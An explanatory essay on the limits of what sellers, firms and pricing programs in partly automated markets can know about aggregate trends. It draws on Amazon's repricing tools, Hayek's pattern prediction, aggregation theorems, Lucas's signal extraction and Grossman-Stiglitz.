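# What participants in machine-mediated economies can and cannot know about overall trends

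## What does a participant in a partly automated economy see?

In a machine-mediated economy, software makes or shapes many decisions about pricing, buying, selling, hiring and production. The participants are the people, firms and programs that act in the economy, and each sees only part of it. Aggregates are quantities that sum or average over many participants, such as the price level or total employment. Economists have long asked how much a participant can work out about them. Automation gives the question a new form because many of the decisions behind an aggregate now come from programs whose rules can be read only by their owners, and sometimes the owners can't read them either.

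A small firm that sells garlic presses on Amazon can leave the pricing to Amazon's free repricing tool. According to Amazon's *Automate pricing*, the seller picks a rule and sets a minimum price and, optionally, a maximum. The tool then changes the price automatically, usually in under 15 minutes. The rule can follow the lowest price on Amazon, the lowest price outside Amazon, or the seller's own recent sales. Sellers compete for the Featured Offer (formerly the Buy Box), which is the offer that appears on the product page with the add-to-cart button.

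This seller sees its own sales, stock and costs, and a fair amount about its rivals. Amazon's *Product Pricing API and Notifications FAQ* lists what a seller's software can receive: a notice whenever any of the top 20 offers for the product changes price, the price of the Featured Offer, a threshold that Amazon derives from prices at other retailers, and the average price customers paid over the last 60 days. Amazon calculates this last aggregate by adding up what buyers paid, leaving out promotions, and dividing by the units sold. The seller receives only the result, so it can know the average price to the cent without knowing whether Amazon sold four hundred of these presses or forty thousand.

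A seller can see rivals' prices but not their pricing rules. Amazon does not name the outside retailers it checks, and the threshold for one garlic press may come from a near-identical press of another brand. The seller also cannot tell how the platform decides which offers to show. Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt (2025), objected to this in a preliminary assessment. It said that Amazon's algorithms calculate shifting price caps, that offers above a cap lose the Featured Offer or disappear from the site, and that the caps are not transparent to sellers. In February 2026 the authority banned the scheme in its existing form. The law firm Linklaters, in *Amazon’s price control scheme prohibited*, notes that Amazon's terms mention possible exclusion but do not disclose how Amazon sets the caps or when an offer loses visibility. Germany's Federal Court of Justice will hear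 the dispute on 26 January 2027, as Schebitz (2026) reports in *BGH verhandelt über Preiskontrollen bei Amazon*.

The seller's local observation is everything the seller can see: its own results, the prices it encounters, its contacts and public announcements. The repricing program is also a participant, but it sees less than the seller does. For instance, its only information about the seller's costs is the minimum price that the seller typed in.

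### How much do machines decide today?

Marketplace pricing is heavily automated, mostly with simple tools. *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues, 2026) describes the typical repricer as a short set of if-then rules that the seller configures, and reports that such tools remain far more common in online retail than ones that learn. Simple rules can still produce a very large number of price changes. The Wolters Kluwer post *A Bee in the Bundeskartellamt’s Bonnet* mentions a German seller with 44,000 products that makes almost a million price changes in 24 hours, or about 23 per product. The post gives no source for the figure, so it is best read as an indication of scale.

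The EU's markets regulator, ESMA (2026), issued guidance on algorithmic trading in February. CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* reports the regulator's remark that professional trading without algorithms is now the exception. Most algorithmic trading is not done by AI agents, meaning AI systems that take actions, such as trading or bargaining, towards a goal with little step-by-step human direction. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed British financial firms about AI in 2026. *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* (Jakubowski, 2026) puts adoption of AI of any kind at 86%. *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 that cites the Financial Times, reports that 80% of the firms had deployed agents, 2% allowed them much autonomy, and fewer than a tenth expected them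 to execute trades within a year. Only about 100 firms completed the survey, so the 2% is about two firms.

Shopping is becoming automated too. According to Hadfield and Koh's *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025), OpenAI released its first agent, Operator, in January 2025. It used a web browser as a person does, by typing, clicking and scrolling. Hadfield and Koh expect such agents to compare prices and buy on people's behalf. A garlic-press seller whose customers use agents has had no chance to learn how those agents buy. Hiring software leaves job applicants similarly uninformed. An applicant rejected by a screening program learns the outcome, but only the employer or vendor has the score and the cut-off.

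### The formal picture

*Economic World Model* (Mi, Ming and colleagues, 2026) models an economy as a partially observable Markov game, a standard model of many decision-makers who each see part of a shared state. Although built for simulation, it also describes well what each participant sees.

At time $t$ the whole economy is in a state $s_t$. The state includes large quantities such as output and inflation, and small ones such as each household's savings and each firm's balance sheet. Participant $i$ never receives $s_t$. It receives an observation $o_t^i$, which depends on the state but reveals only some of it, possibly with noise. From that observation alone it chooses an action $a_t^i$, according to its policy $\pi^i$. The actions of all $N$ participants, together with the current state, then fix the probabilities of the next state:

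$$o_t^i \sim O_i(\cdot \mid s_t), \qquad a_t^i \sim \pi^i(\cdot \mid o_t^i), \qquad s_{t+1} \sim P(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t^1, \dots, a_t^N)$$

Then the cycle repeats. "Markov" means that the past affects the future only through the present state. A participant with a good memory also fits this model, if its records count as part of what it observes.

The garlic-press seller's observation $o_t^i$ contains its sales figures, its costs and the notices from Amazon. Its action $a_t^i$ is its new price, and its policy $\pi^i$ is its repricing rule. The seller does not know the rest of $s_t$, the other participants' policies or $P$, which includes Amazon's method for choosing the Featured Offer. Even if it learned the full state this morning, it could not calculate this evening's state without those policies and $P$.

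In this set-up, a participant "knows" a fact about the economy if the fact holds in every state that could have produced its observation. Suppose the seller's weekly sales fall from 40 to 30 while all the prices it can see stay the same. Fewer people may want garlic presses, or demand may be unchanged and the platform may have moved the offer down the search results. Both states produce the same observation, so the seller does not know that demand has fallen, though it may reasonably think so and estimate how likely it is.

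A seller using a rule-based tool at least knows its own policy $\pi^i$, but a seller using an AI agent may not. Hadfield and Koh point out that developers cannot fully specify what trained systems should pursue, so "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing". Some financial firms already have a similar problem with systems they buy. 凤凰网 reports that only 24% of the surveyed British firms claimed a deep understanding of the AI systems they get from outside suppliers. Such participants only partly understand their own conduct, which is one of the inputs to $P$.

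### What participants know between them

The participants' distributed knowledge is what they could deduce if they all pooled their observations. Each observation leaves a set of states that could have produced it, and pooling leaves only the intersection of these sets. A fact is distributed knowledge if it holds in every remaining state.

The simplest case of distributed knowledge is a sum. If three firms account for all sales of a garlic press and sell 30, 50 and 20 a week, none of them knows that the total is 100, but they could find it by combining their figures. Distributed knowledge can also be a conclusion that nobody has recorded. Suppose one seller knows that a certain factory will close in June but thinks it is only one of many that make garlic presses. Another knows that every garlic press on the platform comes from that factory but not that it will close. Neither knows that presses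 are about to run short, but if either told the other what it knew, the other could infer it.

Participants have good reasons not to share what they know. A seller who sees a shortage coming would rather stock up quietly, and competition law restricts what rivals may tell each other about their planned prices. Market prices still pool some of this knowledge, as the economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945. Official statistics pool some more, but with gaps. Mi and colleagues observe that economic datasets rarely record households, firms and markets together. For example, a survey may capture how consumers responded to an event with no matching record of what firms did about it. Distributed knowledge is therefore a benchmark for what the group could find out, and usually nobody has it.

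Pooling participants' observations is also a limited benchmark, because some facts about the economy have not affected anything that anyone has observed.

### Three different limits

People who complain that they cannot see the whole may mean quite different things, and the differences matter because the remedies differ.

Participants often lack data that somebody else holds. Amazon knows how many garlic presses were sold and the formula behind its price caps, but the seller knows neither. This limit depends partly on law and bargaining power, so it can change. Under the German decision, as Linklaters summarises it, Amazon would have to explain in its terms how any remaining price control works and how often the caps change. It would also have to tell an affected seller which product is concerned, how long the measure lasts, what price triggered it and the threshold behind it. If that order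 survives in court, a German seller's $o_t^i$ will include several more items.

In other cases the participant has the data, but the data fit more than one answer. The experiment by Hillenbrand and colleagues illustrates this clearly with a very small market. Two sellers take turns setting whole-number prices from 2 to 10, following rules fixed in advance. The cheaper seller wins the Buy Box and makes the sale. A rule may depend only on the seller's own price, the rival's price, and whether the seller last won or lost the Buy Box. Even so, the researchers count 67,068 strategies that behave differently.

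Suppose the rival charges 9, our seller charges 8, and the rival then drops to 7. The rival's rule may be "go one below the competitor", "cut my price by two", or "set the price to 7". The seller can see every price but cannot tell which rule the rival is following. The seller could test the rival by cutting to 5. The rival would then charge 4 under the first rule, 5 under the second, and 7 under the third. But the test costs money and shows only what this rival does after losing the Buy Box, and on a real marketplace the rival can change its rule the next day.

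Disclosure would help here, since the rival could show its rule, but it often would not answer questions about causes. Even if every seller on the platform opened its books, they would not show whether garlic presses would be cheaper if people still set the prices by hand, because that market did not exist. Economists run laboratory experiments for this reason. Hillenbrand and colleagues could hold the market fixed while they changed the design of the pricing tool, and could replay the same strategies against different opponents. A real marketplace seldom allows either, but what holds for two sellers in a laboratory may not hold for twenty on Amazon.

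Finally, an answer may change once people act on it. Amazon will calculate for a seller the price at or below which its offer can expect to become the Featured Offer. Amazon's *Product Pricing API v2022-05-01 Model* warns that the result is not guaranteed, partly because competing offers may change. Such changes are likely, since rivals can request the same kind of figure. If two sellers each receive a target price and their programs both cut to it, each cut changes the offers Amazon used to calculate the other seller's target. This can happen even though Amazon could see every offer on its own site when it calculated the targets. Robert Lucas described the problem on a larger scale in 1976, arguing that a change of policy alters people's expectations and decisions, so a relationship estimated under the old policy may fail under the new one. More data alone does not solve this, because a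 forecaster would also need to predict the response to the forecast.

A seller trying to predict next month's price of a garlic press can face all of these obstacles at once. It does not know its rivals' stock levels, cannot infer their pricing rules from their past prices, and will shift the price a little by preparing for the price it expects.

Participants in a partly automated economy may be able to see some trends directly in their own dealings, as a shopkeeper does when every supplier raises prices in the same month. An overview of the whole economy may reveal less than expected, if people with the fullest data available still disagree about which way a trend is going. Either possibility would weaken the claim that anyone can know such an economy as a whole only in overview, that is, know its general pattern or direction without knowing the particular events that make it up. For example,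 someone might know that prices on a marketplace are converging but be unable to give the price of any one item next Tuesday. Hayek called this modest kind of forecast pattern prediction.

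## What is knowledge in overview, and how accurate can it be?

Hayek developed the idea of pattern prediction in a 1964 essay, "The Theory of Complex Phenomena", and returned to it in his 1974 Nobel lecture, *The Pretence of Knowledge*. Both deal with systems of many different parts that affect one another, such as markets. Hayek thought a good theory could explain how such a system works in general, which he called an explanation of the principle. It could also predict what kinds of outcome to expect, but usually not which particular outcome would occur, because that depends on more facts than anyone can collect.

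His example is a ball game between players of roughly equal skill. We could probably predict the result if we knew how attentive each player was at every moment, and the state of their hearts, lungs and muscles, but we can't get those facts. Still, anyone who knows the rules of various games will soon recognise which one the players are playing and what sort of moves to expect. A football fan can be fairly sure that a match will end with fewer than ten goals without knowing who will score them.

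Economists can describe a market in a similar way. They have long had systems of equations that link the prices and quantities of all goods, and these equations would give every price if all the data were known. Hayek points out that Vilfredo Pareto, one of the founders of this theory, thought it absurd to suppose that anyone could find all the data. Even in 1974, Hayek regarded the calculation as the easy part, since computers could do it. A faster computer therefore does not remove the limit unless somebody also finds out what every seller has in stock and what every household wants to buy.

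In physics, statistics can often stand in for the missing facts, since the average speed of the molecules in a gas can matter more than the path of any one of them. Hayek, borrowing a distinction from the mathematician Warren Weaver, called such cases unorganized complexity. In organized complexity, the result also depends on how the parts are connected. For example, four sellers might use repricing programs, two of which always undercut the rival by a cent while the other two never change their price. The statistics on these pricing rules are the same whichever sellers compete with each other, but the resulting prices can differ. If the two undercutters sell the same product, its price falls until one of them reaches its minimum. If each undercutter instead faces a seller with a fixed price, it settles a cent below that price and stays there.

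*Hayek's The Theory of Complex Phenomena*, an introduction to a reprint of the 1964 essay, recounts Hayek's point that we can learn little from statistics about a population of computers unless we also have the code that runs on them.

### Missing data and missing theory

Scheall (2015), in *Lesser degrees of explanation*, calls the shortage of facts a data problem. He argues that Hayek's reasoning also implies a theory problem, which is that a model may leave out variables or connections that matter. Even complete data for such a model would not give a precise prediction.

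Suppose the price of garlic presses depends on the price of steel, the sellers' pricing rules and how often television cooks use a press. An analyst who knows this but has no figures can still predict a pattern, such as that press prices will tend to rise when steel prices do. An analyst who has never thought of television cooks can make only what Scheall calls a partial pattern prediction, and will be unable to explain some price jumps even with better figures on steel.

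Scheall gives each prediction a degree between 0 and 1. A prediction of degree 1 rules out every possible event except one, and a prediction of degree 0 rules out nothing. Other things being equal, more data or a more complete theory raises the degree. However, *Lesser Degrees of Explanation* offers no general way to compare a complete theory that lacks data with an incomplete theory that has plenty. A firm that wants to forecast prices now faces this choice, since it can hire an economist who understands the market or train a program on millions of past prices. We can't tell from philosophy alone which of them will rule out more.

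### Why an average can be easier to predict than its parts

Many aggregates are easier to predict than their parts. An insurer can have a good idea of how many houses will burn down next year without knowing much about which ones will.

The size of this effect depends on how far the parts move together. Suppose that $n$ sellers each have monthly sales growth with standard deviation $s$ around its expected value, and that the correlation between any two sellers is $r$. The variance of their total growth is the sum of $n$ individual variances, each equal to $s^2$, and $n(n-1)$ covariances, each equal to $rs^2$. Dividing by $n^2$ gives the variance of the average:

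$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar{x}) = \frac{n s^2 + n(n-1) r s^2}{n^2} = s^2\left[r + \frac{1-r}{n}\right]$$

The table shows the standard deviation of the average when $s$ is 20%.

| Number of sellers | r = 0 | r = 0.01 | r = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 100 | 2% | 2.8% | 4.9% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 4.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.02% | 2.0% | 4.5% |

The average across 10,000 independent sellers hardly varies. With a correlation of only 0.05 between sellers, it varies more than twenty times as much, or about as much as the average of 20 independent sellers. Adding another 990,000 sellers with the same correlation makes almost no difference.

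Two sellers comparing their monthly growth figures would need more than a century of data to tell a correlation of 0.05 reliably from zero. But someone with the average for all 10,000 sellers could notice within a few months that it varies far more than it would if the sellers were independent.

The correlation comes from common shocks, which affect many participants at once, such as a recession or a change in a platform's search ranking or in an AI model that many sellers use. We can split each seller's growth into a common part, with variance $rs^2$, and an individual part, with variance $(1-r)s^2$. Averaging across sellers removes only the individual parts.

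An observer who knew the common shock exactly could still predict the average growth of the 10,000 sellers with a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points. For any single seller, the standard error would be 19.5 points, barely better than the 20 points without that knowledge. So an observer can predict a market's average growth about a hundred times more accurately than the growth of any one seller in it.

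However, the formula covers only deviations from expected growth. If a forecaster overestimates expected growth by three points for every seller, the forecast of the average will also be three points too high, however many sellers there are.

### When a few firms are very large

The formula also gives every seller equal weight. *The Granular Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations* (Gabaix, 2011) calculates that if an economy had a million independent firms of equal size, each with an output volatility of 12% a year, total output would have a volatility of only 0.012%. Actual fluctuations are around 1%. Gabaix proposes, in what he calls the granular hypothesis, that much of the gap comes from shocks specific to a few very large firms, whereas economists usually explain it with shocks common to all firms.

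For independent firms that all have volatility $\sigma$, where firm $i$ has a share $w_i$ of output, the volatility of the total is

$$\sigma_{\text{total}} = \sigma \sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

If $n$ sellers have equal shares of sales and their growth rates are uncorrelated, the standard deviation of total growth is $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of each seller's growth. For our 10,000 sellers, with $\sigma$ at 20%, that is 0.2%. If one seller instead has 30% of all sales and the rest share the other 70% equally, it rises to 6%.

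Real firm sizes are very unequal and roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the largest firm is about twice the size of the second largest and three times the size of the third. Gabaix proves that aggregate volatility then falls with the logarithm of the number of firms, not its square root. With a million firms, firm-level volatility is divided by about 14 instead of 1,000. The argument assumes that large firms are about as volatile, in percentage terms, as small ones. Gabaix defends this by arguing that if Walmart doubles its number of supermarkets, the new ones are exposed to the same company-wide shocks as the old.

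Gabaix calculates from American sales figures for 2008 that independent shocks to firms would give productivity growth a volatility of 0.63% a year. He argues that standard amplification mechanisms could raise this to the size of actual business cycles. He also finds that shocks specific to the 100 largest American firms account for about a third of the variation in output growth. This estimate depends on separating a firm's own shocks from those it shares with other firms. That is difficult, but Gabaix reports that more careful controls give a similar answer.

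A single firm can visibly move national figures. The OECD calculated that Nokia contributed 1.6 percentage points to Finland's growth in 2000. In December 2004, a single Microsoft dividend of $24 billion lifted growth in American personal income from 0.6% to 3.7%. Di Giovanni and Levchenko (2012) find that shocks to large firms also help to explain why small countries and countries open to trade have more volatile economies. Supply links, as well as size, can give a few participants this much weight. *The Network Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations* shows that shocks to single sectors can move the whole economy if some sectors are much more important than others as suppliers.

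Very large firms make it easier to get an overview, because someone who follows a hundred companies can learn a good deal about an economy of millions. But that person has to know about particular events at those companies. A forecaster in 2000 who understood the Finnish economy in general but had no news of Nokia would have missed a large part of the trend.

### From individual behaviour to total demand

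A forecaster who can predict next month's total may still not know how it would respond to a change, such as a 10% rise in the price of garlic presses. The aggregation problem is the difficulty of justifying the appealing shortcut of treating the buyers as one big buyer and asking what that buyer would do.

The demand for food cannot be calculated from total income and prices alone, because it also depends on how income is distributed. Suppose one household spends half its income on food and another spends a tenth. If each has an income of 50, they spend 30 on food between them. If the first has 80 and the second has 20, they spend 42, although total income and prices are the same. Price changes make the calculation harder because they also redistribute income, for instance from people who buy food to people who grow it.

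In the 1970s, Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu showed the extent of this problem in an exchange economy, where people trade goods they own but produce nothing. A person's excess demand for a good is the amount they want minus the amount they already own. In *Market Excess Demand Functions* (1972), Sonnenschein proved that the total excess demand for a good can follow any polynomial over some range of prices, even when every person chooses rationally.

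Kirman (1992), in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, gives a precise statement of Debreu's version. Three properties of individual excess demand carry over to the total $Z(p)$, where $p$ is the list of prices:

- $Z(p)$ is continuous, so it doesn't jump as prices change.
- The total value of excess demand is zero, or $p \cdot Z(p) = 0$, because people can buy only what their possessions will pay for. This is Walras's law.
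- Only relative prices matter, so doubling all prices changes nothing.

Debreu proved that for any function with these three properties, and any minimum price above zero, there is a group of consumers with ordinary tastes whose total excess demand equals that function at all prices above the minimum. So we can infer almost nothing else about the shape of total demand from assuming that everyone is rational. There may be several sets of prices at which supply equals demand, and the market may not settle at any of them.

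A simple case shows what can go wrong. One trader has ten left gloves, another has ten right gloves, and both want only complete pairs. If left gloves are expensive, the first trader ends up with most of the pairs. If they are cheap, the second trader does. Either way the two of them want ten left and ten right gloves in total, which is exactly what they have, so supply equals demand at every price. You could know everything about both traders' tastes and possessions and still be unable to work out the price. (Gloves are an extreme case, since the consumers in Debreu's theorem will always accept a little more of one good in place of another.)

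Many macroeconomic models avoid the problem by treating all consumers as one "representative" consumer. Kirman argues that this is unjustified outside very special cases, such as when everyone has the same tastes and spends the same proportions of income on each good whether rich or poor. Jackson and Yariv, in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, also find that a representative agent exists only under strong restrictions on what individuals want. Kirman adds that even a representative consumer who always buys exactly what the population buys may prefer one situation to another when every real person has the opposite preference.

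These results show what could happen but leave open how often it does. Crockett, Friedman and Oprea tested this experimentally in *Naturally Occurring Preferences and General Equilibrium*. Each session had 28 participants. Half started with 100 units of a security that paid out on heads, and the other half started with 76 units of one that paid out on tails. Participants chose how much of their holding to exchange for the other security at each of 25 relative prices, and they faced every price twice. The researchers could then add up the choices of any group and calculate at which relative prices its excess demand would be zero.

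About half of the simplest economies, each made up of copies of one pair of participants, had no equilibrium price, several equilibrium prices, or a similar defect. But the researchers also formed four mixed economies of 12 people in each of four sessions, and all 16 had exactly one equilibrium. When these groups traded, prices and holdings usually converged to the predicted values, and the only exceptions were in economies the researchers had already classified as fragile. The researchers attribute the improvement to diversity, since people's odd responses to prices tend to cancel out when the people differ enough.

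This result is encouraging for predicting totals, although a market with two securities and a dozen traders is much simpler than an economy with millions of goods. It also shows that forecasters need evidence on how tastes and possessions vary across the population, as well as the assumption of rationality. Because the result depends on that diversity, it may not hold where many buyers let the same shopping agent choose for them.

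### A simulated economy and the real one

Mi and colleagues simulated the American economy from household behaviour upwards and measured the simulation's accuracy at each level, so their results allow a fairly direct comparison of how accurate it was on particulars and on the economy as a whole.

They first trained neural networks on interviews from 2014 to 2018 in a national survey of household spending. The networks predicted how a household's spending and working hours would change between interviews, given its characteristics and changes in its circumstances. The researchers then placed the simulated households in a conventional economic model with a single representative firm, a bank and a government. They adjusted the model's parameters until its path for 2015 to 2019 resembled the official statistics.

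In interviews from 2020 to 2024, the predicted and actual distributions of household spending overlapped by 94.9%. To calculate the overlap, the researchers divided households into spending bands, took the smaller of the predicted and actual shares in each band, and added them up. A high overlap is easier to reach here because each prediction starts from what the household spent at the earlier interview. Predicting the distribution of changes in spending is a harder test, and the overlap was still 90.9%.

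The simulation predicted the behavior of individual households poorly. Its typical error was 0.883 times the standard deviation of the actual changes for spending, and 0.941 times for working hours. Predicting the average change for every household would score 1. The simulation therefore got the number of households making large spending cuts roughly right, but did little to identify which households they were.

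Some errors remained after averaging because they were all in the same direction. In the survey, 24.1% of people reported no working hours, whereas the networks' predictions implied only 7.0%. This is one reason the overlap for hours worked was lower, at 78.0%.

When the researchers restarted the simulation each year from the latest figures, its one-year forecasts for the whole economy's output, consumption and productive capital in 2024 were all within 0.8% of the actual levels. However, output usually changes by only a few percent a year, so a forecaster who assumed that last year's growth would continue could often come about as close. The researchers also used data they retrieved in October 2026, which included revisions that a real forecaster at the end of 2023 could not have seen.

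Growth rates are more informative. The researchers compared the simulation with Mark Gertler's 1999 life-cycle model, using a run that started from 2014 and received no later data on the state of the economy. The simulation predicted the growth of productive capital between 2020 and 2024 clearly better, with a typical error of 0.42 percentage points against 0.74 for Gertler's model. For output growth the errors were about equal, at 2.71 points against 2.66, and for consumption growth the simulation was slightly worse. Neither model predicted the fall in output in 2020.

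Mi and colleagues then simulated a pandemic by cutting working hours in 2020 to 92% of what households had planned, a hypothetical figure that they did not estimate from the real shock. Output and consumption fell and debt rose relative to GDP, as in reality. The following year, simulated output grew by 5.2%, against 6.1% in the real economy, but consumption recovered by only 3.1%, against 8.5%. The simulation could not predict the pandemic, just as an observer of Hayek's ball game could not predict an injury to a key player, but once the researchers added the shock, it gave a fair picture of what followed. This knowledge may not last, since a change of policy can alter the household behaviour that the networks learned, as Lucas warned.

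### Can a pattern prediction be wrong?

Pattern predictions may seem too vague to test. If a consultant forecasts that prices on a marketplace will converge and they don't, the consultant can say that convergence is taking longer than usual. The philosopher Karl Popper held that a scientific theory must rule out some possible observations, and preferred theories that a few measurements could refute. *Hayek’s The Theory of Complex Phenomena* explains that Hayek was willing to give up some of this testability to better understand complex systems. A critic could reasonably ask what stops people from giving up all of it.

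Hayek replied in his Nobel lecture that pattern predictions are a second best, but that observations can still refute them. A football match with fifteen goals would refute the fan's forecast of fewer than ten. In Scheall's terms, any prediction with a degree above zero rules out at least one event, and is wrong if that event occurs. Scheall notes that people can also excuse failed precise predictions, such as by blaming the measurements.

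I find Hayek's general reply more convincing than his main example.

He attributed mass unemployment to relative prices and wages that were out of line with supply and demand. He said this theory would be false if a general rise in wages, with a constant money supply, did not lead to unemployment. But he conceded that nobody can measure how far actual wages are from the right ones, or test statistically whether the gap causes unemployment. He warned that the inflationary policies of the time would eventually lead to large-scale unemployment, but he gave no date or number, so the warning would have been hard to prove wrong.

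Other pattern predictions are much more precise. In a chaotic system, tiny differences in the starting point grow until particular events cannot be predicted far ahead. But researchers can predict the conditions under which a system becomes chaotic, and then measure whether it does.

The averaging formula also gives testable predictions about markets. If 10,000 equally large sellers are independent, and each one's growth has a standard deviation of 20%, their average growth should almost never be more than 0.6 percentage points from its expected value. A deviation of four points would refute this description of the market, even though the description doesn't predict any particular seller's growth.

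## What can prices and one's own results tell a participant?

A participant who cannot see the whole economy can still respond to changes in it by watching prices. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, illustrated this with tin. Suppose someone finds a valuable new use for tin, or a major source of it disappears. Either event makes tin scarcer and raises its price. Firms that use tin then buy less of it or switch to substitutes, which raises the prices of the substitutes, and so on. Soon many people are using their materials differently, though hardly any of them know why tin became scarcer.

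Hayek thought market participants didn't need to know about overall trends. A firm that cans soup can decide how much tin to buy once it knows how expensive tin has become compared with the alternatives. He compared such firms to an engineer watching "the hands of a few dials". Nobody has to survey the whole market, because each participant's dealings overlap with other people's, and a change in price spreads from one set of dealings to the next.

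The soup firm still doesn't know why tin became scarce, how much is left, or how many other firms are cutting back. This matters little for this week's purchases, but more if the firm is deciding whether to rebuild its factory to use aluminium. Then it would want to know whether the price rose because of a two-week strike or because a mine ran out. It can look up the price of tin for delivery next year, but that is just another price and leaves the cause unknown.

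Hayek also noticed that totals are steadier than their parts. He attributed this to people's constant adjustments, with "B stepping in at once when A fails to deliver", and denied that it was because random changes cancel out. In the averaging formula, such substitution is a negative correlation between A and B, which makes the total steadier than if they were independent. But each sees only the change in its own orders, so neither can infer that the total is unchanged.

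The tin example assumes that tin has become more expensive relative to other things. If every price and wage rose by 10% because there was more money in circulation, nobody would have a reason to economise on tin. So a participant who sees one price rise needs to know whether others are rising too, and it may not be able to see those prices.

### Separating a general change from a local one

Lucas (1972), in *Expectations and the Neutrality of Money*, built a model of this problem. Economists often call it the island model because its two markets cannot communicate. Young people make goods and sell them to old people for money, which the young will spend when they are old. Each market gets half of the money but a random share of the young sellers. The government also changes the total amount of money by a random percentage, which the sellers do not learn until the next period.

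Lucas proved that the price in a market depends on these two unknowns only through their ratio. For example, the price is the same if money increases by 10% and the sellers split evenly between markets, or if money stays the same and a market has about 9% fewer sellers than usual. If there is more money, each unit will buy less next period, so a seller has no reason to work harder. If the seller has fewer competitors, its goods are worth more, so it gains by working harder. Since it can't tell which has happened, it works a little harder in both cases. An unexpected increase in money therefore raises output, even though every seller makes the best possible use of what it sees.

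If only one of the two causes varied, the seller could infer it exactly from the price, so the difficulty arises only because both vary.

A year later, Lucas's *Some International Evidence on Output-Inflation Tradeoffs* put the problem in a form that makes it easy to calculate how much a seller can learn. This version has many markets. The surprise in a seller's own price, $d$, is the sum of a general surprise $g$, which is the same in every market, and a local surprise $l$, which is independent of $g$. Both $g$ and $l$ average zero. The seller sees $d$ and wants to estimate $g$. Estimating a hidden general change from an observation that also reflects local causes is called signal extraction.

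Suppose the seller's estimate is some fraction $k$ of the surprise it sees. Its error is then $g - k(g + l)$, or $(1-k)g - kl$, and the average squared error is

$$(1-k)^2\sigma_g^2 + k^2\sigma_l^2$$

where $\sigma_g$ and $\sigma_l$ are the standard deviations of the general and local surprises. A large $k$ makes the seller mistake local news for general news, and a small $k$ makes it miss general news. The error is smallest when

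$$k = \frac{\sigma_g^2}{\sigma_g^2 + \sigma_l^2}$$

Suppose general surprises have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points and local ones 6 points. Then $k$ is 4/(4 + 36), or 0.1. If the price of the seller's garlic presses rises 10 points more than the seller expected, it should estimate that prices in general have risen 1 point more than expected. The variance of its error is 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, so the standard deviation of its error has fallen from 2 points to about 1.9. If the surprises are normally distributed, the probability that general prices have risen more than expected goes from 50% to about 70%. The seller learns little from this jump, even though a seller that checks monthly would see one this large only about once in 18 months.

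The weight $k$ is also the correlation between any two sellers' surprises, so it shows how much a participant can learn about the whole from its own results. In the earlier example, sellers' monthly sales growth had a standard deviation of 20% and a correlation of 0.05. A seller whose growth is 20 points below expectations should estimate that the market's average growth is about 1 point below expectations.

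Seeing more prices helps, as long as their local causes are independent of each other. The table uses the same numbers as before, 2 points for general surprises and 6 for local ones.

| Independent prices observed | Inferred general rise if their average is up 10 points | Remaining uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 points | 1.9 points |
| 9 | 5.0 points | 1.4 points |
| 36 | 8.0 points | 0.9 points |
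| 400 | 9.8 points | 0.3 points |

A shopkeeper with nine unrelated suppliers can therefore judge the general change in prices much better than one with a single supplier, and a statistical office with 400 prices can measure it almost exactly. A program that collects prices from the web could come close to similar accuracy, but not by collecting 400 prices of garlic presses, because they all depend on the price of steel. Participants also can't look up most of what other firms see, such as their orders and costs.

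Lucas assumes that sellers know how much general and local prices each vary. A seller could not learn this from its own prices, however long it kept records. It would find only a total variance of 40, which could be 4 from general prices and 36 from local ones, or the reverse. In the second case $k$ would be 0.9, and the seller should infer from a 10-point rise in its own price that general prices had risen by 9 points rather than 1. To tell which case applies, and so make the best use of its own prices, the seller needs somebody to have published past figures for the whole economy.

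The formula also implies that people learn more from their own prices in countries where general prices are volatile. If general surprises had a standard deviation of 20 points instead of 2, $k$ would be 0.92. The seller would be less certain about the general price level than in the 2-point case, with an error of 5.7 points, but it would rightly treat nearly all of a price rise as inflation and would hardly change its output.

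Lucas tested this on annual data from 18 countries for 1951 to 1967. In the United States, where total spending was fairly stable, he estimated that an extra 1% of spending raised output by 0.91% in the same year. In Argentina and Paraguay, where spending was very volatile, the figures were 0.01% and 0.02%. The other 15 countries ranged from 0.29% to 0.82%. This is what the theory predicts, but Lucas acknowledged that the sample amounts to only two widely separated points, since the 16 stable countries were so similar. Argentina and Paraguay also differed from the others in many ways besides the volatility of spending.

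### Why prices cannot reveal everything

The sellers in Lucas's model cannot buy more information, but people in financial markets can, for instance by hiring analysts or buying satellite photographs of car parks. When they trade on what they find, they move the price, and others can learn from the price for free. Grossman and Stiglitz, in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980), showed that this free learning has a limit.

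A market cannot be in equilibrium if information is costly and prices reveal all of it. If the price of a share revealed everything that analysts had found, nobody would gain by paying an analyst, because anyone could get the same knowledge from the price. But if nobody paid analysts, the price would no longer reflect such knowledge, and hiring one would become profitable again.

Their model avoids this contradiction by adding noise. The return on the share has a part that traders can learn at a cost $c$ and a part that nobody can learn in advance. The supply of shares also varies at random, and the uninformed traders don't see it. When the price is high, they can't be sure whether informed traders have had good news or few shares are for sale. This uncertainty leaves the informed traders some profit. Traders keep switching between paying and not paying until both groups are equally well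 off.

Let $\rho^2$ be the share of the variation in the learnable part that can be inferred from the price. When some traders pay for information and others don't, the equilibrium is

$$1 - \rho^2 = \frac{e^{2ac} - 1}{n}$$

where $a$ measures how much traders dislike risk and $n$ is the variance of the learnable part divided by the variance of the unlearnable part. If the two parts vary equally, $n$ is 1. If $e^{2ac}$ is 1.2, the price then reveals 80% of the variation in the learnable part, or 40% of the variation in the whole return. Halving the cost of information raises the 80% to about 90%.

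The amount of noise does not appear in the formula. More noise makes it easier for informed traders to hide, so more people pay to become informed, and in this model the two effects cancel exactly. Grossman and Stiglitz proved their results only for particular assumptions about risk and probability, so the exact cancellation may not hold under others. The contradiction they started from does not depend on those assumptions.

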